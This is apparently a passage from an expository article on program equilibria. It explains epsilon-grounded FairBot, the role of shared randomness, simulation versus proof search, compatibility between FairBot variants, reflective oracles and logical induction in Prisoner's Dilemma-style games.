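ε-grounded FairBot runs at most one simulation at a time, which is a serious limitation in games with three players. If each program runs both of its opponents, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, calculate that the process then halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2. For ε = 0.01, that is about 1%. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids the explosion, but a program that sees this opponent defect may not know whether it started the trouble or was punishing the third player.

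Their solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it moves without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the list, with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front.
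4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game with T earlier rounds, and chooses its move in response.

A simulated program has a shorter list before the stopping point, so it acts as if it were in an earlier round. The simulations are at most T levels deep, but there are exponentially many of them, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. Most of the simulations are duplicates, however. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε, as long as choosing a move from a given history takes polynomial time.

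This also allows strategies that depend on more than one past move, such as grim trigger, which defects forever once anyone has defected.

### Why shared randomness matters

If all players receive the same list of random numbers, these programs achieve nearly everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs do. Cooper and colleagues prove that any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their random choices can arise in equilibrium, if each player gets strictly more than the payoff the others can hold it to. The programs match a repeated game exactly only if the players agree on the source of random numbers and on ε, but programs with different values of ε still halt.

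Without a shared list, each program simulates the others using its own random numbers, so different programs may see different histories. Cooper and colleagues show the consequence with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

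Suppose pirate 1 defects at random with probability 3/4. The other two each detect this in simulation at most 3/4 of the time, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does, so the probability that both hire a lawyer is at most 9/16. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates, which averages 13. Its average is then at least 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. It still averages more than 10 if the others punish by defecting instead. With shared random numbers, the other two can coordinate the punishment, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

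The problem disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In these games it doesn't matter whether punishments coincide, and Cooper and colleagues prove that almost the full range of equilibria is available without shared randomness. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 is such a game, because a player's payoff is 1 − a + 2b, where a is 1 if the player cooperates and 0 if it defects, and b is defined the same way for the opponent.

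Other simulation-based programs can do somewhat better. For example, suppose player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, in which case they double to 6. Player 2 then either keeps all 6 or returns 4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns 4, player 2 can raise its average payoff from 2 dollars to 2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return 4, that strategy earns player 2 only about 1.69, and no other rate of keeping everything earns it more than 2. Player 2's program can always return 4 without simulating player 1, so there is no infinite regress.

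But even the most general simulation-based programs can't make full cooperation an equilibrium for the pirates without shared randomness. Each program has an effective round number, given by the depth of its simulations, and the others can detect a deviation only if they are in a later round. A pirate can therefore avoid most detection by defecting only in very late rounds. Exactly which equilibria such programs can achieve is an open question.

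### Is simulation cheaper than proof?

Critch and colleagues report Oesterheld's argument that mutual simulation takes less computation than proving things about the opponent. They disagree because each agent's choice depends on the other's, and a proof search that tries the most promising statements first can resolve this circular dependence all at once, while simulation has to work through it many times.

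Oesterheld partly conceded this to Filan. Reducing ε makes ε-grounded FairBot harder to exploit but lengthens the chain, most of which achieves nothing. He suggested a compiler that recognises the pattern, draws the length of the chain at random and works out the result directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots, every step copies C, so the compiler could return C without running the chain. Filan replied that such a compiler is already checking for certain kinds of proof.

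Whether simulation or proof search takes less computation depends on the opponent. Against DefectBot, ε-grounded FairBot needs at most one short simulation, whereas FairBot_k has to try every string before it defects. If the opponent is a neural network, running it is much easier than proving what it will do, which is one reason Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation. But simulating an opponent takes at least as long as the opponent itself takes to run, so when ε-grounded FairBot simulates FairBot_k, it has to run FairBot_k's proof search.

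For two agents of the same kind, checking a ready-made proof could be faster than running a long chain of simulations, but someone would first have to write it out. Oesterheld has already written a working version of ε-grounded FairBot in a dialect of Lisp.

### Do the two kinds of agent cooperate with each other?

FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, as Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and B be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random numbers". PA proves each of these lines:

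1. □B → A. This is half of FairBot's definition.
2. A → B. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. B, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. Oesterheld treats a random program as an ordinary program that reads a string of random bits, so that PA can prove statements about it. If ε is 2⁻ⁿ, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first n bits are all 0, and a proof in PA can treat the two cases separately.

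Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length, but the argument extends to FairBot_k. Line 3 then becomes □_k B → B, which is what the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires, so both agents cooperate when k is large enough.

CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It doesn't need Löb's theorem to prove this about ε-grounded FairBot, because the implication follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code.

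PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, both agents cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. PA can verify how ε-grounded FairBot acts against DefectBot without the extra axiom of PA+1, because that behavior doesn't depend on a failed proof search.

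FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot therefore all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them because their code differs from its own.

### Reflective oracles

Simulation gives an agent a sample of its opponent's behaviour. An agent might instead want to know the *probability* that its opponent cooperates, even if the opponent is asking the same about the agent. The halting oracle described earlier can't help with this, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not about programs that consult the oracle.

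In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A typical question is whether a program returns C with probability greater than q. For a program that always halts, the oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above q and "no" if it is below q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

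This freedom lets the oracle handle self-referential questions that have no consistent yes-or-no answer. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will return C with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong, because the program would return D after a "yes" and C after a "no". The oracle instead gives each answer half the time, so the program returns C with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed.

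In a program game, an agent can use the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates if the oracle reports that the opponent's probability of cooperating is higher than that number. If both players do this, their probabilities must be equal, but any value from 0 to 1 is consistent. Filan remarked to Oesterheld that whether copying the opponent works in this case depends on the particular oracle.

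Adding an ε chance of cooperating outright removes the ambiguity. If both players cooperate with probability p, then p = ε + (1 − ε)p, whose only solution is p = 1. The computable version needs ε to end the simulations, but here the oracle always answers, so ε is needed only to rule out outcomes other than full cooperation.

Reflective oracles don't produce cooperation by themselves. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that agents that use one to maximise their expected payoff, treating the other players' behaviour as fixed, play a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that they defect.

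No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate the oracle's probability of answering "yes" to within 0.1. A second program could then estimate that probability for the question of whether it will itself return C with probability greater than 1/2, and return D if the estimate was at least 1/2 and C otherwise. The second program's move wouldn't be random, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, but the program would do the opposite of what the oracle predicted. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can produce estimates that eventually converge to some reflective oracle, but it can't determine when an estimate is close enough.

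### Logical induction

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and unlike a reflective oracle, it is computable. Levine describes it as a stock market for arithmetical sentences. Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

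An agent can assign a degree of confidence to "my opponent cooperates" and update it as the search for a proof continues. Its confidence converges to 1 if PA proves the sentence, to 0 if PA refutes it, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if PA does neither.

ConBot, which cooperates if PA is consistent, and IncBot, which cooperates if PA is inconsistent, are both in the last group. In the long run their prices add up to 1. An agent that cooperates when the price is above 1/2 can therefore tell them apart, unless both prices settle at exactly 1/2. But the definition of logical induction doesn't guarantee that ConBot gets the higher price, so the agent might wrongly cooperate with IncBot instead.

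The method is more reliable for bounded consistency statements. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any computable function f, the day-n price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if f grows so fast that a proof of the statement would be far too long to find by day n. PrudentBot_k may fail to cooperate with FairBot_k because it can't find a short proof that a search fails. An agent that accepted a high price instead of a proof might avoid this problem, although the price can be badly wrong on any particular day.

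Two agents that rely on prices don't necessarily cooperate with each other. Suppose each cooperates if the price of the other's cooperation is above 1/2. High prices make both agents cooperate and low prices make both defect, so traders can't profit from correcting the prices. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, but it has no counterpart for these agents. They also lack FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because an opponent may defect even when the price of its cooperation is high. A program can calculate the prices, but the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.
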